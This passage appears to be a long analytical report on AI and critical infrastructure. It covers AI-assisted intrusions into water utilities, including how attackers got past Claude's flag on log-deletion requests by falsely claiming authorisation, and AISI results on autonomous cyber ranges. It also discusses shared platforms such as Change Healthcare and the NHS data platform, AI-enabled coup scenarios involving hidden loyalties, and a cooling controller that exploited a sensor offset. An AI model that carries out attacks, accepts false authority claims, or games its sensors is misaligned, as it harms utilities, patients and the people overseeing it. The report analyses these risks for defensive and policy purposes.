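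Dragos's advice deserves more caution, because the company sells the service it recommends. It argues that utilities can no longer rely on prevention alone and need to monitor their industrial networks. Prevention did work at the gateway. A password of 12 random letters and digits has 62¹², or about 3 × 10²¹, possible values, so a million guesses would have roughly a 3 in 10¹⁶ chance of finding it. Using AI to write scripts faster makes no practical difference to those odds. But a factory-set password would have let the attacker in, and the office network's defences had already failed. Monitoring could also have helped, since a burst of failed logins is easy to detect.

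Getting through the gateway would not have been enough to damage the plant. Help Net Security argues that most attackers lack the engineering knowledge to do that. It contrasts an intruder who destroyed the refrigeration compressors at an Israeli food producer, apparently because he understood the machinery, with malware aimed at Israeli water plants. The harmful part of the malware was unfinished, and a coding error made the program delete itself. In Monterrey, Claude recognised an important server, but the case did not test whether it knew how to make the pumps or the chlorine dosing dangerous, so the article slightly overstates the case when it says that Claude supplied the missing knowledge.

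In August, three months after Dragos published its findings, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers made by Siemens. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reports that the agencies called this an evolution in attackers' capabilities and thought the attackers were probably studying targets for later attacks. The AI-written tools in Monterrey had got no further than a login page. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) also describes tests in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities use. Dragos' judgement was reasonable for the models in use last winter, but it may already be out of date.

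### The same work done by engineers

Most of what Claude did for the attacker is also routine work for the utility's own engineers. They search the network for unrecorded devices, read manufacturers' manuals to learn which default passwords to change, and write scripts because checking hundreds of machines by hand takes too long. A security tester hired by the utility would also try the passwords. A request for help with mapping the network or trying passwords does not by itself show whether the utility has agreed to the work.

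OpenAI made a similar point. It told Infosecurity Magazine that it had banned the accounts involved, that other companies' models had carried out the attacks, and that GPT-4.1 had analysed and summarised what the attackers collected. It called such analysis "inherently dual use". Any single summary is dual use, but an account that submits internal records from one government body after another should look more suspicious. Anthropic also banned accounts in responding to Gambit's findings in February. It said that it uses examples of malicious activity to improve Claude and that Claude Opus 4.6 includes probes that can disrupt misuse.

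Filtering suspicious requests one at a time would mostly block engineers. Suppose that in one month engineers send a model a million questions about industrial equipment and attackers send 100. A filter that catches 99% of the attackers' questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the engineers' would block 99 hostile questions and 10,000 legitimate ones. A developer can do better by looking at the whole session. SC Media reports that Claude flagged requests to delete logs and command history, which an honest tester would rarely need to do. The attackers got past this by claiming to be authorised. A developer could prevent that by checking with the utility before lifting any restrictions.

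Bans and checks work only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that the two open-weight models it tested trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. One of them, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026 and performed about as well on simulated attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released shortly before the Mexican campaign began. An attacker could therefore probably repeat much of the Monterrey intrusion today without an account that a developer could ban.

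### Fast attackers and slow repairs

The industry body WaterISAC, in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, notes that within hours of entering the office network, the attacker was trying to reach the control systems. Few plants can repair a weakness that quickly. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, writes that even testing an update can interrupt a service people depend on, and many operators are short of staff and money. A security executive quoted in SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* says a typical water utility has one IT person for everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers.

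A simple calculation shows how much the attackers' speed matters. If attackers need a time *A* to exploit a newly discovered flaw and the plant needs a time *R* to repair it, the plant is exposed for

*R* − *A*

or not at all if *A* is longer than *R*. Suppose a plant installs updates only during a yearly shutdown, so that a new flaw waits six months on average. The Australian minister Tony Burke's rough figures for *A* were two and a half years in the past and ten hours now. With the old figure, the plant would normally have repaired the flaw before anyone could use it. With the new one, it is exposed for almost the whole six months. Even faster attackers would add at most another ten hours, whereas a plant that cut its repair time to a week would remove about 96% of its exposure.

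Many attacks on plants, however, do not need an unpatched flaw. Help Net Security reports that a group believed to be linked to Iran has used manufacturers' own configuration software to connect to controllers left open to the internet. Staff can often disconnect such a controller or change its password without waiting for a shutdown. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", and to take old systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them effectively, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A water utility could apply the second part of this advice by cutting a pump controller's outside connection while the pump keeps running.

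The damage so far has been modest. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reports that attacks on US water systems affected pressure in some towns and led to precautionary boil-water notices. The August warning about AI-generated scripts concerned a type of controller that had played a key part in those attacks, but this does not show how much of the damage AI made possible.

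Defenders can use the same abilities. Two British government pilots helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). AISI had several models look for weaknesses in its own research platform, and each found something worth patching. These were government computer systems rather than pumps and valves, and the weaknesses still have to be fixed once they are found. If a model finds 60 in a day and a utility can fix five a month, the repairs will take a year, so the utility should start with the weaknesses that an outsider can reach.

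For now, AI models probably help attackers more than small utilities, because an attacker can act on a model's advice immediately and a utility with one IT person cannot. A large utility may benefit more than an attacker, because it has accurate plans of its plant and legitimate access to every device, and can use the model before an intruder arrives.

### Results on simulated networks

The security company Frenos tested ten unnamed models on planning attacks against industrial systems. The three best produced a workable plan in about 90% of attempts, and the best open-weight model did so in 36%. But the researchers gave the models information about the targets, and some plans left out necessary steps or assumed access the attacker did not have, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The study did not show that a model could carry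 out such an attack by itself.

AISI tests whether models can carry out attacks as well as plan them. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and lets a model attack them without human help. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes one range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The other two ranges in the table simulate office networks.

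| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower (industrial control) | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | Spring | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (office network) | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
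| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened office network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Every completed run |

The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which appears to contain its latest published result on an industrial range. With only ten attempts, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The early version's failure revealed little about industrial skill because the model got stuck on the office part of the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The newest models are much better at office networks, so they would probably do better on Cooling Tower.

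Their December result is striking because AISI had not planted a route through Zero Energy. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models had some help, since AISI had switched off their safeguards and one of Windows' security features, and a mistake in the router settings gave them a better starting position than intended. But AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

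The biggest difference from a defended plant is that nobody in these ranges was watching. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), and almost certainly if it could keep trying. Suppose instead that staff notice half of the failed attempts and shut the attacker out each time they do. The chance of ever succeeding is then

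0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46%

Better monitoring would lower it further. A real plant may also have protection that does not depend on its network, such as a float switch in a water tank. An attacker who took over the pump's controller would still have to defeat that switch.

Real plants are in some ways easier to harm than a cyber range. The NCSC points out that Zero Energy may be more secure than many working office networks. Industrial equipment can also react badly to unexpected commands, so an attack that would count as a failure on a range could still interrupt the water supply.

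## Shared platforms and who controls them

When attackers shut down one water utility, neighbouring utilities can lend it staff and tankers. If thousands of organisations rely on one platform, a single attack can stop them all at once, leaving few neighbours able to help. A shared platform also gives its operator power, even if the platform never fails, because users may find it hard to leave.

The 2024 cyberattack on Change Healthcare, which handled about a third of US medical claims, shows how one failure can disrupt many organizations that share a platform. England's NHS Federated Data Platform and LOGINK, China's state-backed system for tracking freight, raise the question of who controls such platforms. None of the three is an AI agent, but agents that work across many hospitals or ports would need platforms like these.

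### Nine weeks without a clearing house

Change Healthcare, which belongs to UnitedHealth Group, passes claims from hospitals and doctors to insurers and sends back the replies. If 1,000 hospitals each dealt directly with 100 insurers, they would need 100,000 connections, but with a single clearing house they need 1,100. This is why so many hospitals and insurers use the same one.

On 21 February 2024, the ransomware group ALPHV BlackCat encrypted large parts of Change Healthcare's systems, according to the American Hospital Association. AAFP's *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024) reports that the company restored most of them by late April. In the meantime, many hospitals and doctors could not send claims, and some patients waited longer for insurers to authorise treatment.

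In a survey of about 1,000 hospitals in March, the American Hospital Association (2024) found that 94% had suffered financially and 74% reported effects on patient care. More than 80% had cash-flow problems, and nearly 60% of those put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. The association lobbies for hospitals, and hospitals in trouble had more reason to answer, so the percentages may be too high.

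A separate Florida survey produced a figure reasonably close to the national one. Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial losses for hospitals stemming from Change attack* reports that 106 hospitals there expected to go without $1.3 billion in cash a month, or about $400,000 a day each. In the national survey, about half of all hospitals reported at least $1 million a day, which implies an average of at least $500,000. Much of this money was late rather than lost, but hospitals still had to pay their nurses while they waited for it.

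How long a hospital could hold out depended on its savings and on how much of its income came through Change. If its income normally equals its spending, it has cash for *D* days of spending, and a share *s* of its income stops, the cash lasts

*D* / *s*

days. A hospital with 30 days of cash that sent all its claims through Change would run out after 30 days, less than halfway through the outage. If only a third of its income came that way, the same cash would last 90 days. The American Hospital Association also found that the harm varied with cash reserves, backup suppliers and reliance on Change.

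The attackers also took personal data, and restoring systems from a backup cannot undo that theft. Change's final count was about 192.7 million people, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*. That is more than half the US population and the country's largest known health data breach. The true number may be lower because, according to the HIPAA Journal, the company could not remove every duplicate when a person's name was spelled in different ways. AAFP reported that doctors' practices were still dealing with financial and legal consequences more than two years later.

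### England's hospital data platform

The NHS Federated Data Platform joins up information that English hospitals keep in separate systems. To schedule an operation, for example, staff may have to check one system for the patient's needs and another for a free operating theatre. The platform shows both together. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a briefing for MPs, describes it as an overlay on existing records that does not copy everything into one central database. Each NHS trust, which typically runs one or more hospitals, has its own version, as does each integrated care board, which plans and buys care for an area. NHS England runs a national version.

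Staff use the platform to manage waiting lists, fill operating theatres, allocate beds and plan when patients can go home. One board's chief executive showed a minister how he could use it to see how many ambulances were waiting outside a hospital. According to published descriptions, the platform helps people make these decisions but does not make them by itself. But a ranking or a missing name on a screen can affect who gets treated first, as the insurers' algorithms showed.

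A group led by the US software company Palantir won the contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years, in November 2023. NHS England's *Contract explainer* says the contract committed the NHS to only three years, from March 2024 to March 2027, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one more. The NHS had to give notice by December 2026 if it did not want the first extension.

### Who owns the data and the software

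According to NHS England, Palantir has no ownership rights in patient data and may not sell the data or train AI models on it. The NHS owns the parts it commissioned, including the canonical data model, a common set of definitions for terms such as beds, dates and patients. Palantir still owns Foundry, the product on which those parts are built.

Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, said that the contract delivers "no software – not one line" and that the supplier owns even the specially written software, according to TechRadar's *'NHS users report that it is awful to use'*. This contradicts NHS England's account of the parts it commissioned. Both agree, however, that the NHS cannot keep running Foundry without a licence.

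Matt Hennessy, who runs data and analytics for NHS Greater Manchester, told MPs that the platform is like a bank vault in which each trust has a box (Health and Social Care Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). A trust that moves to another vault can take the contents but has to leave behind some of the tools it used to make them. For example, a hospital could take its operating theatre schedule and the definition of a free theatre, but might have to rebuild the program that matches patients to theatres.

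Access to data is a separate question from ownership. NHS England had stopped requiring engineers to get permission for each project in one part of the national system, where data could still identify patients. Wrigley objected that outside engineers, including Palantir's, now had administrator access. Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister responsible, replied that everyone needed a legitimate reason for access, which was time-limited and recorded. She also apologised because an official privacy assessment had mentioned only NHS staff. Wrigley objected to what the engineers could do and cited no case of misuse. The audit could reveal misuse, but NHS England's own team runs it.

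### What the platform has achieved

Palantir credits its software with 110,000 additional operations, a 15% cut in discharge delays and a return of £5 for every £1 spent, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Palantir hits out at Commons committee after MPs call for NHS contract*. The first two figures come from comparing hospitals before and after they adopted the platform. *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)*, a July 2026 ruling by the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, notes that such comparisons cannot show cause and effect, because other things changed too.

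The Health Foundation, a charity, compared hospitals using the discharge tool with similar hospitals without it and found no evidence of measurable improvement among those using it, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Health Foundation analysis of the impact of the Optimised Patient Tracking*. In a comparison of roughly this kind, if discharge delays fell by 15% at hospitals with the tool and by 14% at those without it, the tool would explain only about one percentage point of the fall. Koopman (2026), in *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to*, reports a claim, based on NHS data, that the tool cut delays by as much as 28%. The hospitals adopted the tool at different times and may have used it differently, so an average could hide gains at some of them.

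Hennessy warned about another measure, the length of waiting lists. The platform can help staff remove people who have died or already had treatment, which shortens the list without anyone else being seen sooner.

The number of trusts using the platform is also disputed. NHS England counted 139 trusts as live in June 2026, but The Week's *Palantir's controversial NHS contract* cites a report that 52 of them had used none of the platform's applications. UA.News' *29 NHS trusts have not launched or do not use Palantir system* reports that the Guardian, after more than 100 freedom of information requests, found 29 trusts that were listed as benefiting from the platform but said they did not use it. NHS England's count includes trusts that use the platform only for data transfer or reporting.

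A government review body projects costs of £1.1 billion over the programme's life and benefits of £808 million, according to TechRadar's *Will replacing Palantir solve the NHS's fragmented governance problem?*, written by a software company's security chief. That is 73p in benefits for each £1 spent, compared with Palantir's estimate of £5. The two estimates must count different costs, benefits or periods. Imperial College London is due to finish an independent evaluation in 2029.

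### The planned exit in 2029

Healthcare Management's *Government urged to drop Palantir's Federated Data Platform* reports that two parliamentary committees urged the government to leave the platform in 2027. Critics object to Palantir's work for the Israeli military and US immigration enforcement, and to the NHS's dependence on one supplier. The health committee argued that patients who distrust the company may stop sharing their data. Gill had told the committee that the NHS cannot choose suppliers based on political preference.

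On 16 November 2026, the new minister, James Frith, announced that Palantir will keep its NHS contract until March 2029 and that the NHS will start looking for a replacement in the second half of 2027. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The next contract will emphasise open standards, meaning published formats that any supplier can use. Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid for it.

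The timetable is tight because the government expects the procurement to take 18 months. If it begins in July 2027, it will end around January 2029, two months before Palantir's contract does. If it begins in December 2027, it will end in mid-2029, after the contract has expired. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, told MPs that replacing a supplier can take one to three years, including the procurement, and that the NHS would have to pause improvements to the old platform while the new one caught up.

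Hospitals might keep their service even if the handover is late. europeanpowell's *One end date is not an exit*, a blog critical of Palantir, reports the campaign group Foxglove's claim that the contract obliges the company to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. Foxglove concludes that the government could have left in 2027. That may be right, but the NHS would then have depended on a supplier it had just dismissed. It could be in the same position in 2029 if the replacement is late.

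### LOGINK and the world's cargo

LOGINK is a free platform, backed by China's transport ministry, that lets companies and authorities track shipments and exchange freight data. The 2022 brief *LOGINK*, by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes the platform's cooperation agreements with more than 20 ports outside China. LOGINK also exchanges shipping data with ports in Japan and South Korea through an older network.

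A record of one container's journey reveals little, but someone with millions of records could work out which factory depends on a single supplier, or which port's closure would cause the most trouble. The commission warned that China could use LOGINK to find weaknesses in American supply chains and to follow US military cargo on commercial ships. In December 2023, Congress barred ports from using LOGINK if they receive certain federal grants.

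These concerns are about what the Chinese government could do. The brief documents agreements and possible access, but no case in which officials used the data to harm a company or a country. The agreements also vary in how much access they give. A port that shares arrival times reveals much less than one that shares cargo lists.

The lack of known abuse is weak reassurance, because a person can read a database without leaving a trace visible to a foreign port. The NHS can check its own records of what Palantir's engineers looked at, but a European port has no comparable way to check what a ministry in Beijing does with shared data. Restricting LOGINK before anyone has proved abuse is therefore defensible, although ports lose a free service. The American restriction also does not stop a foreign port from sharing records of cargo bound for the United States.

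### Two accounts of how people lose power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions without anyone planning it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. As AI does more of this work well and cheaply, competition pushes organisations to replace people.
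3. Organisations that no longer need people have less reason to listen to them.
4. Lost influence in one area weakens it in others. People with less economic power, for example, find it harder to get protective laws passed.
5. The change becomes hard to reverse, because people no longer have the means to insist.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and colleagues, 2025) is about deliberate seizures of power. A leader trying to take over a country illegally normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI could do their jobs. The danger grows if the AI systems obey one person, if someone has given them a secret loyalty that inspectors cannot find, or if only a small group has access to the most capable systems.

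A simple calculation shows why replacing staff matters in both accounts. Take an illegal order that needs 500 officials to carry it out, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

If copies of one agent do all 500 jobs and respond alike, the same 1% chance of refusal applies only once, so the order succeeds 99% of the time.

The calculation overstates the protection that people provide. Officials influence each other, fear punishment and often obey, and an organiser may manage without the few who refuse. The agents' uniformity could also be a safeguard, because if a developer built the agent to refuse illegal orders reliably, all 500 copies would refuse. Whether they refuse therefore depends on who writes the agent's rules and who can change them. Davidson and colleagues recommend building such refusals into AI systems, testing for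 hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the strongest models.

### Can staff still refuse?

The NHS platform so far offers little evidence that people can no longer say no. Dozens of trusts have not used it. An NHS planning document appeared to require every trust to adopt it by 2028–29, but officials later explained that trusts with better tools could keep them. Layla Moran, who chairs the health committee, said that some staff were avoiding the platform because of Palantir, though Gill disputed that. Campaigners and MPs also got an end date, though it was two years later than they wanted. The health service still depends on doctors to use its software and patients to share their data, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that this kind of dependence on people will be lost.

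UnitedHealth's care coordinators had less freedom, judging by the reported target for patients' stays. Replacing them with an agent would remove the freedom they still had, unless its designers gave a nurse or the patient another way to object.

Both cases concern ordinary decisions about spending and care, not anything like a coup, and elected politicians and courts can still overrule the organisations involved. The cases can show whether an organisation keeps people who are able to refuse, which has varied more with its management than with its software.

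### Do people keep the skills to take over?

A hospital that wants to reject a platform, or survive its failure, needs staff who can do the work without it. During the Change Healthcare outage, hospitals found workarounds, but most called them very labour-intensive.

Doing a job by hand also takes enough people, not just people who know how. If a hospital sends 3,000 claims a day and each takes 20 minutes by hand, the work takes 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts. Ten billing clerks could process 240 claims in one shift, 8% of the total, and would have to begin with the largest or most urgent.

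Hennessy told MPs that NHS reforms in England had led data specialists to take voluntary redundancy, and that failing to develop staff had left the service too reliant on its suppliers' skills. NHS England replies that its own staff build and maintain many of the national tools and that it trains local teams. Both may be right, because a growing central team does not help a local board that has lost its only experienced analyst.

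These losses came from job cuts, so they do not show that people forget how to do a task when software does it for them, which is what CISA warned plant operators about. An organisation could measure this loss of skill by switching off the software in a safe exercise a few times a year and recording how long staff take and how many mistakes they make. If the results get worse each time, the staff are losing practice. NHS England's contract requires a yearly disaster recovery test, but the stated purpose is to confirm that suppliers can restore the service. Passing the test would not show whether a ward could manage for a week without the service.

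### What it costs to leave

Palantir can benefit from the NHS's dependence without breaking the contract or misusing any data. If switching to an equally good rival would cost a customer *S*, and the customer expects to use the new system for *n* years, the current supplier can charge up to

*S* / *n*

a year more than the rival before switching saves money. With a switching cost of £60 million and a four-year contract, that is £15 million a year. A contract can fix the price for a while, but the problem returns at renewal, and *S* grows with every application that staff build on the old platform.

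Hennessy agreed with Moran that the hospitals which started with very little were now most at risk of lock-in. These hospitals also seem to benefit most. A hospital that used to manage its waiting list on spreadsheets gains a lot from the platform and has nothing to go back to.

The government's behaviour suggests that these costs are real. Ministers reviewing the contract concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive", according to The Week's summary of a Financial Times report. The blogger europeanpowell, relying on another account of the newspaper's reporting, writes that Britain's grid operator gave Palantir a contract without holding a competition because its critical processes depended too heavily on the company. If that is correct, it is a stronger example than the NHS, because dependence on Palantir was the reason for not considering other suppliers.

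But customers do sometimes leave. Gill told MPs that the housing ministry had ended its Palantir contract for the Homes for Ukraine scheme, and the ministry says its replacement saved millions, according to the same blog. That scheme was much smaller than a platform for England's hospitals. Leaving therefore seems possible with enough money and preparation. The later steps in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, in which people can no longer reverse the change, are still a prediction.

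### The case for central coordination

Keeping every hospital's systems separate also harms patients. An urgent referral can get lost between two systems, and an operating theatre can stand empty because nobody knows that another hospital's patient could use it. During the Covid pandemic, combining data gave the NHS a better national picture than it had before. Computer Weekly's *MPs heard Manchester is better than FDP. It seems they were misled*, an opinion piece, argues that the NHS spent over 20 years trying and failing to connect its existing systems. It adds that Greater Manchester's admired alternative analyses data well but does not manage patients' treatment inside hospitals.

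Coordination can save money as well. Imagine 100 hospitals whose daily number of emergency patients varies independently with a standard deviation of 10. If each keeps spare beds for two standard deviations, they need 20 each, or 2,000 in total. The standard deviation for all of them together is

10 × √100 = 100

so a shared reserve of 200 beds would give the same margin. The real saving would be much smaller, since patients cannot travel across the country for every free bed and an epidemic fills all the hospitals at once. Even a fraction of it could pay for more staff or shorten waits.

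A central platform may also fail less often, because one large operator can afford better security than 100 small ones. If 100 hospitals ran separate systems, each with a 5% chance of a serious outage in a year, about five hospitals would have one annually, and more than 15 would be very unlikely. A shared system with a 1% chance would cause an average of one hospital outage a year, but all 100 hospitals would go down together, about once a century. Whether that is better depends on how much worse a joint failure is, since ambulances can go to the other 95 hospitals when only five are down. The Change Healthcare attack shows how bad a joint failure can be, but it does not show that thousands of separate billing systems would have been safer overall.

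The benefits of the NHS platform, including any lives or money saved, are still unproven, but the argument for sharing information is strong. Although Nigel Shadbolt of the Open Data Institute questioned the dependence on Palantir, he told MPs that one could not reasonably oppose a federated platform as such. Sharing information does not require giving one company or official control over everything done with it.

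### Open standards, exit rights and divided authority

Open standards make it easier to leave a shared platform. If every clearing house accepted claims in the same format, a hospital could send its claims to a different one without rewriting its billing software. The NHS has gone part of the way with its canonical data model. Karin Smyth (2025), in *NHS*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, wrote that NHS England was publishing the model on the code-sharing site GitHub. Shadbolt wants the NHS to get guarantees that the model contains nothing Palantir owns. A common data format does not carry over the programs that use the data, so hospitals would also need written descriptions of how each application works, including rules such as how to decide which patient gets a cancelled slot.

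An exit right is worth little if the customer has never tested it. The NHS could move one hospital to a different supplier while the Palantir contract is still running, and record the cost, the delay and everything that stops working. The trial would cost money and inconvenience one hospital, but it would replace the guess for *S* with a measurement before the NHS signs its next contract. Under Hennessy's preferred design, the NHS would buy storage, analysis and display separately, so it could replace one part at a time. It would then need to keep enough specialists to make the parts work together.

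Dividing authority protects against misuse by people who have no wish to leave. The NHS platform already does this in part by letting each trust control who can use its own version. An independent body could also check the access records. With agents, the important power to divide would be the power to change the rules that all the copies follow. For example, a discharge agent working in 100 hospitals could be set to accept a new rule only after both the NHS and an independent clinical body had approved it, and each trust could still keep the old rule. Getting two approvals takes longer, which matters in an emergency. The NHS contract therefore includes step-in rights, which let the NHS take control of the service in an extreme event. Such powers need an expiry date because they can otherwise become permanent.

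Backup suppliers help limit the harm from failures and reduce dependence on a single company. A hospital that sent a tenth of its claims through a second clearing house every day would know that the connection worked and could increase the share during an outage. It would pay two sets of fees, and the second company would need enough spare capacity to take on many new customers at once. The hospital would also need to know where both companies run their software, because two clearing houses that rent servers in the same data centre can go down together.

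## Data-centre cooling and the proof of safety in industrial control

Servers overheat and shut down without cooling, so two clearing houses that rent servers in the same data centre also depend on the same cooling. In 2018, Google let a machine-learning controller run the cooling at several of its data centres. Its engineers put fixed limits on the controller and kept the old automation ready to take over. Industry has long had methods for proving that such protection works, but those methods rely on properties that language-model agents mostly lack.

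Google's controller is an AI agent without a language model. Neural networks predict quantities such as temperature and energy use, and a search program picks the settings with the best predictions. An earlier version, from 2016, only made recommendations. Gamble and Gao (2018) write in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that staff found it too much work to carry out the recommendations by hand and asked whether the system could do it. Google therefore gave up human approval for convenience and needed another way to keep the system safe.

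### One five-minute cycle

In a large cooling plant, chillers and outdoor cooling towers remove heat from water, and pumps circulate the cold water. Google's controller adjusts this equipment every five minutes. DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane later tested a similar controller in a group of university buildings and a mixed-use building with shops, flats and a clinic. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe its cycle in detail:

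1. The controller reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures, water flows and which machines are on. (Google's data centres supply readings from thousands of sensors.)
2. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, including the water temperature and the number of pumps. It leaves out any combination that breaks one of 59 fixed rules.
3. Ten neural networks predict what each combination would do over the next 15 minutes. They estimate the energy use and 24 other quantities that have to stay within limits.
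4. The controller discards combinations that would probably break a limit. It usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use from the rest.
5. The building's own control system checks the chosen settings and can change them before passing them to the equipment.

The controller is more cautious when the ten networks disagree. It keeps a combination only if

μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the standard deviation of their predictions, and u is the limit. Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F (about 7°C), and the average prediction is 44.4°F. If σ is 0.4, the sum is 44.8 and the combination stays. If σ is 0.8, the sum is 45.2 and the controller discards it.

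In 5% of cycles, the controller tries a promising combination whose results it predicts with less confidence, to learn from the outcome. At 288 cycles a day, it runs about 14 small experiments on a working plant, all using combinations that have passed the checks.

If the controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or found no permitted action, the building returned to its ordinary rule-based automation. Staff could also switch the controller off at any time, and only a person could switch it back on. Google's data centres have a similar fallback, which hands over control gradually so that the equipment does not change speed suddenly.

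### Who measured the savings

Google reported in 2016 that its recommendations had cut cooling energy by up to 40%. The industry still cites that figure, although Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the claim because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it.

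The building trials used a better comparison. The AI and Trane's ordinary controller ran each plant on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand. They had also tuned the ordinary controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in a commercial data centre of a controller that had learned from past operating records. Gao later co-founded Phaidra, which sells autonomous cooling agents. GeekWire's *Fresh off $50M round, this Seattle startup cuts data center cooling energy* reports that Phaidra's technology also saves cooling energy.

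| System | Reported saving in cooling energy | Who measured it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recommendations, 2016 | Up to 40% | Google | Company report |
| Google's automatic control, 2018 | 12% at launch, about 30% after nine months | Google | Comparison with performance before AI control |
| Two building sites, 2022 | 9% and 13% | DeepMind, Google and Trane | Alternate days |
| Commercial data centre, 2025 | 14–21% | The researchers, some from a company involved in the work | Live experiments |
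| Phaidra | 25% | Not stated | News report |

None of these figures comes from a clearly independent measurement. In June 2026, FLUIX AI (2026) reported that its software had controlled the cooling at a data centre in Tennessee for several months without breaching the site's service agreement. The reported saving of 0.4 MWh a day, equal to about 17 kW of continuous power, came from a model.

The savings are physically plausible, though. Zhan and colleagues point out that a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed, but use only 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4 of the power. Google's staff learned from the AI's recommendations to spread cooling over more equipment, which is consistent with this. Cooling takes about 30–40% of a typical data centre's energy, so a 30% saving on cooling would cut total energy use by 9–12%.

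Limits on the controller reduced this saving. Gamble and Gao write that they deliberately kept the controller within a narrower range than it could have used, and planned to widen it as the technology matured.

### Problems that the building trials exposed

The limits were difficult to write down because the building managers could recognise an unsafe situation but had never had to list every rule in mathematical form. Some rules conflicted, so the controller sometimes had no permitted action. Others were so tight that the ordinary controller broke them too. The engineers worked with Trane to relax several rules. That was reasonable here, but an operator could erode its safety margins by loosening a limit whenever it blocks a saving. Someone who is not responsible for the savings should approve such changes.

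Another problem was that the ordinary controller had nearly always used the same settings, so a neural network could predict its results well from the weather and demand alone. Luo and colleagues found that their model's predictions often did not depend on the settings at all. The model scored well on past records but could not be used to judge which action was better. Ten networks trained on those records could all have the same fault, and their agreement would then wrongly suggest that the prediction was reliable. The engineers found the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as it should. For example, running a second chiller when demand is low should raise energy use.

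The sensors also disagreed in one case, where a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, which the controller had to keep at or below 45°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor would show 45°F. Luo and colleagues describe this as a useful correction, which it is if the main sensor is right. Otherwise, if the chiller's sensor is right, the water is 2°F too warm and the controller cannot detect the error. A second check that reads the main sensor would also miss it.

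### Safety integrity levels

A separate protective device can catch such errors. IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety in electrical and electronic systems, has a definition, quoted in Rausand's *System Reliability Theory*, that distinguishes the control system from the safety-related systems. In a data centre, the controller is designed to keep the servers cool at low cost. If the air gets too hot, a safety function could force the cooling to full power regardless of the controller's commands.

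The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency trip, the level depends on the chance that it fails when needed. For a function that works continuously or often, the level depends on the rate of dangerous failures, which leave it unable to protect people or equipment. The middle columns follow *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024).

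| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Reduction in risk | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
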